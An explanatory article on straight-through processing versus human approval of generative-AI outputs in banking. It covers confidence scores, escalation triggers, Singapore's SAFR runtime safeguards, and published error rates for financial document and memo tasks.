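# Straight-through processing and human-in-the-loop control of generative AI in financial workflows

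## What are straight-through processing and human-in-the-loop control?

Straight-through processing (STP) means handling a transaction or document from start to finish with no manual step. Under human-in-the-loop control, an output takes effect only after a person approves it. Banks and other financial firms have used both for decades, mostly with software that follows fixed rules. Generative AI models, mainly large language models, produce text, code or structured data in response to an input. They can repair a rejected payment or draft a credit memo, and firms now also have to decide whether to send out the result immediately or have a person approve it first.

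### From paper tickets to the STP rate

Before automation, a payment order reached a bank on paper, by telephone or by fax. A clerk typed it into the payment system, and a supervisor compared the entry with the order before releasing the payment. Cross-border payments went through these steps at more than one bank and could take days.

Securities trading had a similar problem. In London equities, sales staff wrote orders by hand, traders worked from those tickets, and other staff then sent out the contract, so an order for 100,000 shares could be recorded as a different number at each step. A long gap between the trade and its settlement (the exchange of shares for money) gave people time to fix such mistakes. London cut that gap from ten business days to five in the mid-1990s, which removed much of that time. The remedy was STP, which captures the order once, at its source, and has every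 later system read that record.

The usual measure of success is the STP rate, the share of items completed with no manual step. It measures only labour saved, so a payment that goes to the wrong account with no manual step raises the rate as much as a correct one.

Some items fall out of STP because the software cannot read them. For example, a field may be empty, or the sender may have typed a bank's name and address where the system expects a code, or added a note such as "please credit urgently". Other items are readable, but the bank's rules send them to a person because the amount is above a limit or the currency is rarely traded. Generative AI can help with unreadable fields, but not with limits the bank set on purpose.

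Although STP is an old idea, full STP is still rare in some very routine work. SaaScada, a company that sells core banking software, surveyed 150 innovation leaders at UK banks in March 2026. Only 10% to 13% of the banks fully automated tasks such as standing orders, direct debits and interest accrual, according to The Paypers' *SaaScada finds UK banks unprepared for agentic AI*, while 37% to 42% relied heavily on manual processing and exception handling for them. SaaScada profits if banks think their systems are out of date, so the exact percentages may overstate the problem. Still, much of banking had not reached STP even with rule-based software when generative AI arrived.

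### Maker-checker

The supervisor who compared the typed entry with the paper order was applying maker-checker, the banking rule that one person prepares a transaction and another approves it. Modern payment systems enforce the rule through permissions that prevent whoever enters a payment from also releasing it. The rule guards against mistakes, and also against theft, since no employee can move money alone.

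Human-in-the-loop control of a model resembles maker-checker with the model as maker. When two people filled these roles, both had looked at the transaction by the time it left the bank, and the checker could ask the maker what a puzzling entry meant. When a model replaces the maker, only one person looks at the transaction, although the approval screen may look the same as before.

### One test for telling the designs apart

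Firms and vendors use "human in the loop" loosely, sometimes for any arrangement that involves a person. A stricter usage depends on whether the output can take effect before a person acts.

Under human-in-the-loop control it cannot. The repaired payment sits in a queue until someone approves it, and if nobody comes, nothing happens.

Under straight-through processing (STP), an output can take effect without a person approving or even seeing it. Under human-on-the-loop control, outputs also take effect immediately, but a person monitors them and can stop or reverse them. The value of this monitoring depends on whether outputs can be reversed. In many payment systems, a settled payment is final, and the sending bank can only ask the receiving bank to return the money. A person monitoring these payments can stop further wrong payments but may be unable to recover one that has already settled.

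Selective review combines the two approaches. An output waits for a person to review it if it meets a set trigger, such as a large amount or a low confidence score (a number meant to show how likely the output is to be correct). All other outputs take effect immediately. Passing an item from the automated path to a person is called escalation.

The test measures when the check happens, not how good it is. A reviewer who approves every item without reading it still meets the definition of human-in-the-loop control. An analyst who carefully examines a sample of yesterday's payments is not in the loop, even if the work is useful, because the check comes after the payments were made.

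Other classifications sort systems by capability and permission together. Ajay Rawal and Kostis Chlouverakis of the consultancy EY describe a five-level scale, which Newsbeast's *Τράπεζες και Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises in Greek. The levels are, in order: assistants that suggest or summarise, systems that carry out low-risk tasks with approval, agents that act within preset limits, systems that coordinate several agents, and full autonomy over important decisions. Such a scale is useful for describing a firm's ambitions but less useful for questions of control, because the level alone does not determine whether a system that coordinates several agents releases payments by itself or waits for a signature.

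### What generative AI changes

Suppose a payment instruction reads "pay Hansen Marine, usual account, Bergen branch, invoice 4471", with no bank code. Rule-based software rejects it, but a language model can work out which bank the sender probably means, look up the code and fill in the field. This extends STP to free-text instructions that it previously could not handle. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists payment exception handling among the document-heavy jobs that suit generative models, which can extract fields, interpret free-text instructions and prepare a proposed resolution.

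A generative model's errors can be harder to notice than those of rule-based software. When rule-based software cannot parse an item, processing stops and a person finds the item in the reject queue. A model that misreads the Hansen instruction may instead enter a different bank's code, which looks like any correct entry. Mao and colleagues note that generative models can produce unsupported statements and fabricated citations, and a credit memo containing either can read as smoothly as a sound one. A firm that replaces rules with a model may therefore see its STP rate rise while some failures that would have reached the reject queue go unnoticed. The number of such failures depends on the model and the task.

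A language model's outputs can also vary between runs, because it assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and commonly draws from among them. The same instruction can therefore produce different repairs. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but small differences in computation or a supplier's update to the model may still change a result. Cognizant's *Scaling AI in banking* contrasts agents with deterministic bots, which do a task the same way every time and so behave predictably even when there are a hundred of them. Cognizant is a consultancy that sells help with this problem, but the technical point is standard. One successful test on a given input therefore does not establish what a model will do with that input next time, as it would for a rule.

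Part of the remedy is to give the model less to do. Mao and colleagues argue that the strongest designs let the model interpret the task and choose the tools, and leave calculation to specialised software. On a payment desk, ordinary code can check that an account number is well formed, which catches a garbled number but not a valid one that belongs to the wrong company.

### Drafting and acting

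A model that drafts passes its output to someone else, while an AI agent carries out several steps itself, using tools such as a payment system, to reach a goal. Mao and colleagues say the practical difference between agents and assistants, which mostly recommend or draft, is how much of the task the system completes. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, expects a shift towards agents. *The Mills Review*, its review of AI in retail finance, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

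A system described as an "agent" may use either straight-through processing or human-in-the-loop control. Infor.pl's *Agenci AI już pracują w bankach. Ludzie wciąż patrzą im na ręce* reports that Lloyds Banking Group in Britain uses several cooperating agents to analyse suspected debit card fraud, and that they supported staff on more than 10,600 cases in 90 days. The agents recommend a resolution and the bank's specialists make the final decision, so the decision is under human-in-the-loop control no matter how many steps the agents complete first.

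With agents, the timing test has to apply to every action, not just the last one. For example, a payment-repair agent might email the sender to ask for a missing account number, then propose a repair for approval. The payment waits until a person approves it, but the agent has already sent the email without approval. If the email went to the wrong customer, it has already disclosed information.

### A payment desk in numbers

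The table compares the designs using a hypothetical bank desk where a model repairs 10,000 rejected payment instructions a day. All the numbers are invented, and they are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Assumption (invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Repairs per day | 10,000 |
| Repairs that are wrong | 2%, or 200 a day |
| Reviewer's time per item | 3 minutes |
| Cost per review | $2 |
| Average loss per uncaught error | $150 |
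| Detection rate (share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects) | 70% |
| Items that a filter flags for review | 20%, or 2,000 a day |
| Share of all errors found among the flagged items | 80%, or 160 a day |

The desk's STP rate is 100% if every repair takes effect at once, 0% if every repair waits for approval, and 80% under selective review, where only the flagged items wait.

In this example, the filter flags 2,000 repairs, of which 160 (8%) are wrong. The other 8,000 contain the remaining 40 errors, a rate of 0.5%. A reviewer therefore finds errors sixteen times as often in the flagged repairs as they would in the rest. Whether a real filter can separate good repairs from bad this well is an empirical question, and the value of reviewing only the flagged repairs depends heavily on the answer.

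The calculation uses an average loss of $150 per wrong repair, but real losses would be uneven. Many wrong repairs would lead to a fee and an apology, and a few would cost much more. The calculation also assumes the same 70% detection rate for every pile, though a person who sees one error in twelve items may well read differently from one who sees one in fifty.

### How far firms have gone

On first reading, surveys of AI in finance disagree widely about autonomy. Most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what they counted.

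*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, found that only 2% of AI use cases had fully autonomous decision-making. It found that 55% had some degree of automated decision-making, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous, meaning they could make a range of decisions alone but involved a person in critical or ambiguous ones. This is selective review in the terms used above. The survey is of limited use for understanding generative AI, because only 17% of the use cases involved foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which generative AI rests. The most common type was gradient boosting, an older technique that firms use for tasks such as scoring transactions for fraud.

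For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms, 203 of them fintechs, between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 52% were active in agentic AI, with 29% still piloting it and 23% at the more mature stages, which the centre calls scaling and transforming. Participation was voluntary, the firms rated themselves, and smaller institutions were relatively numerous. More importantly, the survey asked about the stage of adoption, so "scaling" could include both firms whose agents only prepare case files and firms whose agents send money.

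The newest UK survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), covers authority more directly. It was again run jointly with the FCA and came out on 26 October 2026. It had 196 respondents, but only the full survey, which 105 firms completed, included the questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the shares below, and a firm could appear in more than one row. The last column is an approximate translation, since the survey asked what agents may do, not precisely when a person steps in.

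| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Nearest design |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% | Human-in-the-loop control |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% | STP within limits, or human-on-the-loop control |
| Act, with human approval required for certain actions | 22% | Selective review |
| Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | STP or human-on-the-loop control, with a wide remit |

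Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms. This figure can't be compared directly with the 2% from 2024, which was a share of use cases rather than firms. The headline adoption rates, 75% of respondents using AI in 2024 and 86% in 2026, also need to be compared with care because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. Generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a shift that looks too large to be explained by those changes.

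The 46% row deserves more attention than it usually gets beside the 2% row. Nearly half of the firms had an agent that executes within predefined rules, and such an agent may well act before any person does. This probably also explains much of the apparent conflict between the Bank's survey and one by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit. The Alliance found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, as CIO Dive reports. If "autonomy" includes acting within fixed limits, the two surveys' findings are closer than they look.

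A bank can have AI agents without relying on them much. Boston Consulting Group studied 26 systemically important banks and found that agents made up no more than a tenth of the AI solutions at 88% of them, according to Infor.pl. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

In the full UK survey, which provides the best available figure for payments, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year, DIGIT reports. These figures suggest that a bank letting a model repair and release 10,000 payments a day without approval would be unusual. *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports that 21% of the 1,754 business and government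 leaders EY surveyed across all sectors let agents initiate financial transactions. The two surveys cover different populations, and a retailer's agent reordering stock is very different from a bank's agent moving a customer's money.

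## How does a workflow decide which outputs wait for a person?

The software around a model, not the model, usually determines which outputs wait for a person. It runs each output through a series of checks and sends any that fail a check to a person or back to the sender. The Hansen Marine instruction from the payment desk shows one order in which a bank might run the checks.

### One payment repair, step by step

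In a hypothetical example, a desk receives a payment instruction for $18,400 with no bank code. The model returns a record with the beneficiary, bank code, account number and amount filled in, and a confidence score of 0.97.

Ordinary code checks the format first. An international bank account number (IBAN) contains two check digits. The code moves the first four characters to the end, converts letters to numbers, divides the result by 97 and accepts the account number only if the remainder is 1. A single mistyped digit always changes the remainder. Some workflows send a failed record back to the model for another attempt, but about one random number in 97 passes, so enough attempts can produce an account number that is well formed but wrong.

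The code then compares the record with the bank's own data, for example to check whether this customer has paid this account before. Next, it compares the confidence score, 0.97, with a threshold of, say, 0.95. Finally, a policy check applies the bank's limits however good the repair is. This check must be separate from the confidence test, or a high score could override a limit.

If the repair passes every check, the payment goes out. If a check raises a doubt, or policy requires approval, the payment waits for a reviewer. If the payment breaks a rule that no reviewer may waive, such as a ban on paying a sanctioned company, the software rejects it. In each case, the software logs the instruction, the model's version and output, the result of every check, the outcome and the name of anyone who approved the payment. Auditors may need this record later.

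One trigger is enough to hold a payment, so a new trigger can lengthen the queue but never shorten it. The 20% of payments that the desk reviews might consist of 5% over the amount limit, 6% to new beneficiaries and 9% with low scores. A bank that adds a rule after every incident and never removes one slowly moves back towards reviewing every payment.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule holds every payment of a certain kind for human review, such as those that exceed a limit, go to a new beneficiary or cannot be undone. Such rules are based on a payment's possible consequences. Chia Der Jiun, who heads the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, argued in November 2026 that controls should be stronger where an agent has more discretion and its actions have more impact, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts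 login details*.

Rules of this kind are easy to explain and test, but they may not select the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose the desk held its 2,000 largest payments each day, and errors were equally common in large and small payments. The queue would contain about 40 of the 200 errors, and the rest would go out. The rule might still be worth having, since those 40 would involve the most money.

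A new-beneficiary rule is better suited to catching a model's mistakes. It holds a payment if the model produces an account number that the customer has never used, but not if the model confuses two suppliers that the customer already pays. A rule that holds irreversible actions will hold every payment on a system where all payments are final. People also adapt to fixed rules, and a customer who learns that the limit is $50,000 can send two payments of $30,000.

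### Disagreement with a database or a second model

Some triggers hold a payment when two sources give different answers. If the customer's last twelve payments to Hansen Marine went to one account and the repair names another, the payment waits. This check holds a correct repair if Hansen has just changed banks and the database is out of date. The check fails less visibly when the model took the account number from that same database, because the repair then matches the database even if the entry is wrong.

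A second model gives a more independent comparison. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, used two models from different families, Qwen and Gemini, to extract fields from invoices and advertising order forms. Agreement between the models was one of the more informative signs that a value was correct. When they disagreed, the method kept the value with the higher overall score instead of automatically sending the field to a person. On real invoices, with a target of at most 10% errors, this raised the share of fields it could release from about 40% to 49%.

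Two models can still make the same mistake, because they may have been trained on much of the same text and may both misread a blurred scan. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources would be. How much weaker depends on the documents.

### What a confidence score has to do

A useful confidence score needs calibration and separation. Calibration means that scores match accuracy, so that about 90% of the outputs that score 0.9, for example, are correct. Separation means that wrong outputs tend to score lower than right ones.

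A score can be calibrated without separating correct outputs from wrong ones. If the desk's model gave every repair a score of 0.98, the score would be perfectly calibrated, because 98% of the repairs are correct. It would also be useless as a trigger for human review, because no threshold could separate the 200 wrong repairs from the rest.

Researchers usually measure separation by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They often measure calibration by the expected calibration error, the average gap between the scores and the actual share of correct outputs.

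### Three sources of confidence

**Token probabilities.** A common confidence score is the average log probability of the tokens, or short pieces of text, that a language model writes. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) tested this score with a small, 2-billion-parameter model on 10,705 general questions, nearly all of them reading comprehension. The AUROC was 0.80 when the average covered only the answer and 0.64 when it also covered the surrounding formatting and explanation. A payment desk would presumably do better to score the account number separately from the rest of the record.

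Token probabilities measure how predictable the text is, not whether it is true. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), a study of invoice extraction, points out that a model working from an unreadable scan can give high probabilities to tokens that copy the scanning software's mistakes. If that software has turned an 8 into a 3, the model may copy the 3 and give it a high probability. Some suppliers also do not give customers token probabilities.

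The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence. This works badly with small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, the stated scores took only eight distinct values and had an AUROC of 0.57.

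The financial results are not much better. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of 8 to 27 billion parameters on financial charts and documents. When the models assessed their own answers, 87% to 94% of the wrong answers still received confidence above 0.8. Jin and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.74 for stated confidence.

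*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026), however, reports an AUROC of 0.845 for Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence on shop receipts. Most of the bad results come from small or inexpensive models, so larger models may well give more useful confidence scores. But a single set of receipts is weak evidence for this, so a bank would need to test its own model on its own documents.

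**Agreement between repeated answers.** Because outputs vary between runs, a firm can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers match. Jin and colleagues asked five times and got AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.73, no better overall than stated confidence from a single call. Repetition exposes an error only if the answer changes between runs, and for many of the extraction errors, the models returned the same wrong value every time.

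Repetition also produces coarse scores. *Beyond Logprobs* notes that five yes-or-no answers allow only six possible values. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasting, asked models for a yes or no ten times and found the resulting probabilities less accurate than those the models stated directly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combined the two methods by averaging the stated confidence of the answers that agreed. The expected calibration error was about 18 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and 31 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training cut these errors to 10 and 18 points, which are still large for anyone setting a threshold.

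### Combining the signals

Results improve a lot when researchers train a separate scoring model on examples of right and wrong outputs. Alves and Vermeersch trained a simple classifier on the language model's internal state, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Jin and colleagues' score combined 34 features, including how legible the print was, whether the value was where that field usually appears on similar documents, and whether a second model agreed. In one of their examples, Gemini confused the sender with the recipient and gave a confidence of 0.95, while the combined score was 0.15.

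The table shows the share of outputs a workflow could release using each kind of score while keeping errors among the released outputs to about 10%. The columns come, in order, from Alves and Vermeersch, Jin and colleagues, and Gurram. The first row matters when comparing columns because the tasks differed in difficulty.

| | General questions | Invoices and order forms | Receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
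| Outputs correct before any filtering | 81% | 52–64% | 49% |
| Released using stated confidence | 0% | 0.1–7% | – |
| Released using repeated answers | – | 0–0.4% | – |
| Released using token probabilities | 72% | – | – |
| Released using a trained score | 86% | 49–72% | 32% |

A 10% error rate would be unacceptable for payments, but stricter targets are much harder to meet. With a 5% target, 15% of answers to the general questions could be released without review using token probabilities, and 62% using the trained classifier. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that almost no answers about the financial charts and documents they used could be released at that target.

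Checks on format and arithmetic contributed little to Jin and colleagues' scores because the errors were mostly well formed and the documents had no account numbers with check digits. The researchers expect such checks to matter more on trade orders, which do contain these numbers. None of these tests used payment repairs, where free text is common and the starting accuracy may be much higher.

The studies seem to disagree about whether confidence scores mainly lack calibration or the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is calibration, because the simple methods ranked answers about as well as the trained ones but were badly overconfident. Alves and Vermeersch found that stated scores were fairly well calibrated but could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. Separation is probably the harder problem for a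 bank with a good record of past repairs, because the bank can use that record to fit a correction that maps raw scores to observed accuracy. Alves and Vermeersch did this for their classifier and cut its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006. Such a correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so it cannot fix a score that ranks badly. A bank starting on a new type of document has no such record, so poor calibration is a serious obstacle for it too.

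### The risk-coverage curve

Each threshold determines coverage, the share of items released, and risk, the error rate among those items. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score reliably separates correct outputs from incorrect ones, also lowers risk.

The desk's filter is one point on such a curve, with 80% coverage and 0.5% risk. The table compares it with a filter that picks 2,000 repairs at random and with a perfect filter.

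| Filter | Released | Wrong among released | Held | Wrong among held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 0 | – |
| Random | 8,000 | 160 (2%) | 2,000 | 40 (2%) |
| The desk's filter | 8,000 | 40 (0.5%) | 2,000 | 160 (8%) |
| Perfect | 9,800 | 0 | 200 | 200 (100%) |

The random filter and the desk's filter have the same STP rate and need the same number of reviews, but the random filter releases four times as many errors.

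The model's accuracy limits how many outputs any filter can release. If a share *a* of all outputs is correct, and the firm accepts an error rate of at most *e* among those it releases, coverage (the share released) cannot exceed *a* / (1 − *e*). With 52% of outputs correct and a 10% error limit, the ceiling is about 58%. Several of Jin and colleagues' results are close to their ceilings, so in those cases a more accurate model would raise coverage more than a better score would. Khanmohammadi and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own data.

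The ceiling can also be used to check published claims. *Beyond Logprobs* reports 99.1% accuracy with 80% of predictions released and 73.3% across all predictions. Those figures cannot all describe the same set of predictions, because even if every correct prediction were among the released 80%, accuracy there would be only 73.3 / 80, or 91.6%.

The best point on the curve for a firm depends on what errors and reviews cost, and on how many reviews its staff can do. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats staff capacity as a hard limit. The firm chooses a threshold using one set of past documents and tests it on a separate, unused set. If no threshold satisfies every limit, the system does not qualify to run without review, and the firm must not loosen the threshold after seeing the test errors. Suppose the desk could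 review only 2,000 repairs a day and its policy allowed a risk of 0.2%. With its current filter, the risk at that capacity is 0.5%, so the desk would have to improve the model, hire reviewers or give up on automatic release.

### Why a tested threshold can still miss its target

Gurram examined the usual procedure for setting a threshold, in which a firm picks the loosest one that met its error target on past documents. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 fields from 800 receipts, and the target was a 10% error rate among released fields. The procedure failed for several reasons.

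Errors come in clusters because a receipt that is hard to read tends to produce several wrong fields. A thousand fields from fifty receipts are therefore less informative than a thousand from five hundred receipts. Gurram estimates that clustering roughly halved the effective amount of evidence. Payment instructions probably cluster by customer, since one company's odd template can cause errors in every instruction that company sends.

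Training a score and setting its threshold on the same data caused a bigger problem. When Gurram did this with a flexible score, the system released 42% of fields and looked excellent, but 12.7% of the released fields were wrong. Using separate data for the two steps reduced the error rate to 9.2% and the share released to 27%. A processing fault also left many fields with identical scores, and the smallest group that any threshold could then release had an error rate of 11.4%, which was over the target.

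Even the repaired procedure meets the target only on average. Its main version released 32% of fields with 9.6% errors, but the error rate exceeded 10% in nearly half of the repeated trials. A much stricter method, which treats each receipt as one unit of evidence, gave a guarantee but released only 6% of fields. Jin and colleagues also offer a statistical guarantee, but clustering may weaken it if their method treats fields as independent.

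New kinds of input are another problem. Alves and Vermeersch tested their classifier on six sets of questions it had not trained on. At a 5% error target, it could release 21% of the answers, down from 62%, even with a new threshold chosen for those questions. No other method could release more than 0.4%. They recommend that people also review some high-confidence outputs, which amounts to a random trigger. This is the only trigger described here that can find errors all the others have missed.

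### Singapore's SAFR framework

On 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of financial firms published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which sets out a standard design for these checks. It covers AI agents that can take actions such as starting a payment or submitting a trading order. Eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and OCBC, helped develop it, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*.

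SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components:

- **Agent identity** ties each proposed action to a registered agent, before any other check.
- **The controls repository** holds the rules that apply, drawn from law, the firm's policies, product terms and the customer's own instructions.
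- **The disposition engine** compares the action with those rules and selects an outcome.
- **The audit log** keeps a record of every decision, in a form that reveals tampering.

The components exchange a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The disposition engine has four possible outcomes, three of which roughly match designs already described.

| Outcome | The Hansen payment | Nearest design |
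|---|---|---|
| Execute | Goes out at once | STP |
| Execute and flag | Goes out, marked for a person to look at | Human-on-the-loop control |
| Pause for approval | Waits for a person | Human-in-the-loop control |
| Deny | Does not go out | – |

Under SAFR, the choice of design is made separately for each action, so a firm does not have to choose one design for a whole workflow.

The framework is strongest at checking whether an agent is authorized to take a given action within set limits, but an authorized action can still be wrong. An agent with permission to repair payments up to $50,000 stays within its mandate when it sends $18,400 to the wrong Bergen account. SAFR would stop that payment only if the firm had put a suitable control in the repository, such as a comparison with past payments or a confidence threshold, and those controls have all the weaknesses described above.

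Firms can build SAFR into an agent so that it produces a record before each action, or install a gateway that intercepts an existing agent's requests to other systems. Fintech News Singapore lists use cases from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore. Some agents in these pilots carry out routine payments and treasury transactions within preset mandates. Others review documents for wealth managers or draft material for client meetings, and mistakes in that work are easier to catch before they do harm.

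SAFR is not binding: it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and it does not indicate what future guidance will require (Baker McKenzie, 2026). MAS is preparing separate guidelines on AI risk management, which will cover agents. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that by October MAS had also released open-source software that implements SAFR for firms to experiment with. The next phase includes a "know your agent" protocol, which a bank could use to learn whom a customer's agent represents and what it has permission to do.

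### How often builders include an approval step

SAFR describes what careful firms might build, while *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examines what people publish on n8n. On this platform, users connect language models to email, databases and other services with little or no programming. The study covers 6,003 public workflow templates from all fields, not just finance.

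Each template is a file that lists the steps and the connections between them. The researchers wrote software that started at each language-model step and followed the connections for up to six steps, looking for an external action such as sending an email or updating a database. It then recorded the steps in between. They checked 200 workflows by hand and found that the software had classified the paths correctly.

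| Between model output and external action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person's approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| Logic, such as a condition or format check | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing (direct link) | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No external action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

Logic and direct links together account for 68.32%. Excluding the last two rows, where there was no path to examine, 3.9% of the workflows include a person's approval. Even that may overstate how often a person approves outputs, because one path with approval put a workflow in the first row even if its other paths had none. However, the software counted only explicit approval steps and may have missed informal ones.

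The finding covers how workflows are designed, not what happens when they run. Many public templates are demonstrations, and a bank's private systems could be very different. An "external action" can also be harmless, such as posting a summary to a team's chat. Still, people often copy templates, and if one lacks an approval step, the user has to notice that it is missing.

In one of the researchers' case studies, a user uploads an invoice through the chat program Slack, scanning software turns it into text, and a Claude model extracts fields such as the vendor and the amount due. Ordinary code then repairs the formatting, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing database records. Clear cases continue automatically, but for ambiguous ones the workflow sends a Slack message and waits for a person to approve the invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid or archive it.

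This is a fairly careful form of selective review. It flags malformed, duplicate or ambiguous records, but nothing in the workflow fully checks the extracted fields against the original invoice. If the scanning software misread $1,840 as $1,340 and no existing record contradicted it, the wrong amount could reach the database without anyone seeing it.

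## How often are unreviewed outputs wrong, and how far do errors spread?

The payment desk's 2% error rate is made up. Error rates in published tests on other financial work range from under 2% to well over half. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted as one output, which might be a field, a sentence, a whole memo or a whole spreadsheet. Most of the tests also used older models, so the best current models would probably do somewhat better.

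### Reading documents

Strict scoring partly explains the 52% to 64% accuracy that Jin and colleagues measured on invoices and order forms, since a company name with one extra word counted as wrong. Between 85% and 98% of the values the models returned appeared on the page, so many of the errors were real text in the wrong field, such as an invoice's print date instead of its issue date. Software that only checks whether a value appears in the document would accept these errors.

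Error rates also differ between fields of the same document. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on 750 bank cheques and scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of true values found. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, scored 1.00 on the bank's name, 0.96 on the amount and 0.79 on the date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 99% of the true dates, but it tended to list anything that looked like a date, so it returned 686 wrong dates along with 304 right ones.

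### Accounting and spreadsheets

Bookkeeping from raw documents is much harder than copying fields. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, contracts and bank statements from invented businesses. The models had to write the accounting entries and produce a balance sheet, or report that the documents contradicted each other. The best model, GPT-5, produced an exactly correct balance sheet 46% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash was right on about nine in ten of the easiest bundles and almost none of the hardest.

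Newer models still make many mistakes on long tasks. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, had 20 agents build 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch. The top agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex software, passed 16% of the tasks. A pass also required good layout, down to right-aligned figures, so a spreadsheet that failed could still have correct numbers. On numbers alone, the best agent was fully correct on 59% of the tasks rated medium or harder, and on 45% of the hardest. One wrong answer failed a task, and one task asked for 130 answers.

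Misread instructions, such as paying a full monthly salary twice a month, caused 44% of the attempts with wrong numbers, and poor professional judgment caused 28%. Together, these two causes accounted for 85% of such attempts by the Claude and GPT agents. The stronger agents rarely produced a broken workbook, so their errors tended to be in spreadsheets that looked finished.

### Compliance and customer service

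Evidence on compliance work is thinner. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) tested a system that sorts money-laundering alerts into those to dismiss, monitor or escalate. Its F1 score for escalation was 0.62. If missed and unnecessary escalations were equally common, the system would have missed 38% of the alerts that deserved escalation, and 38% of its escalations would have been unnecessary. The alerts were synthetic, so error rates on a bank's real alerts could be quite different.

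In *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) had three models search the web for bad news about people and give each person a risk score from 0 to 1. People under US sanctions averaged 0.73 to 0.86, and prominent computer scientists averaged 0.03 or less. These averages do not show how many sanctioned people scored low. Computer scientists with long publication records are also easier to clear than customers who share a name with a fraudster.

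A model can produce the right output but break a rule in the process. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested seven models on simulated customer service in regulated industries. In banking, 132 of 140 runs reached the right result, but only 8 also followed every required step. For example, an agent might file a customer's dispute correctly but never mention that the bank needs written confirmation. A bank that checked only its final records would count this as a success.

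The 6% figure reflects a strict standard, since a run failed if it missed even one minor step. A language model did part of the grading. Its grades matched a human expert's on 88% of 120 runs, but the researchers had used those runs to tune it. Still, 95% of its "fail" grades matched the expert's, so grading mistakes probably explain little of the gap.

### Investment and credit memos

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error rate depends heavily on whether claims or whole memos are counted. Four AI systems wrote 1,440 memos on 30 public companies, using only official documents such as quarterly filings. Software split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with the same documents. The documents contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims, but around four in ten memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

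If each claim independently has a probability *p* of being wrong, a memo with *n* claims has a probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of containing at least one error. The table applies this formula to each system's average and compares the result with what Luo and colleagues measured.

| System | Claims per memo | Claims contradicted | Memos with an error, if errors were independent | Memos with an error, measured |
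|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63 | 1.8% | 68% | 37% |
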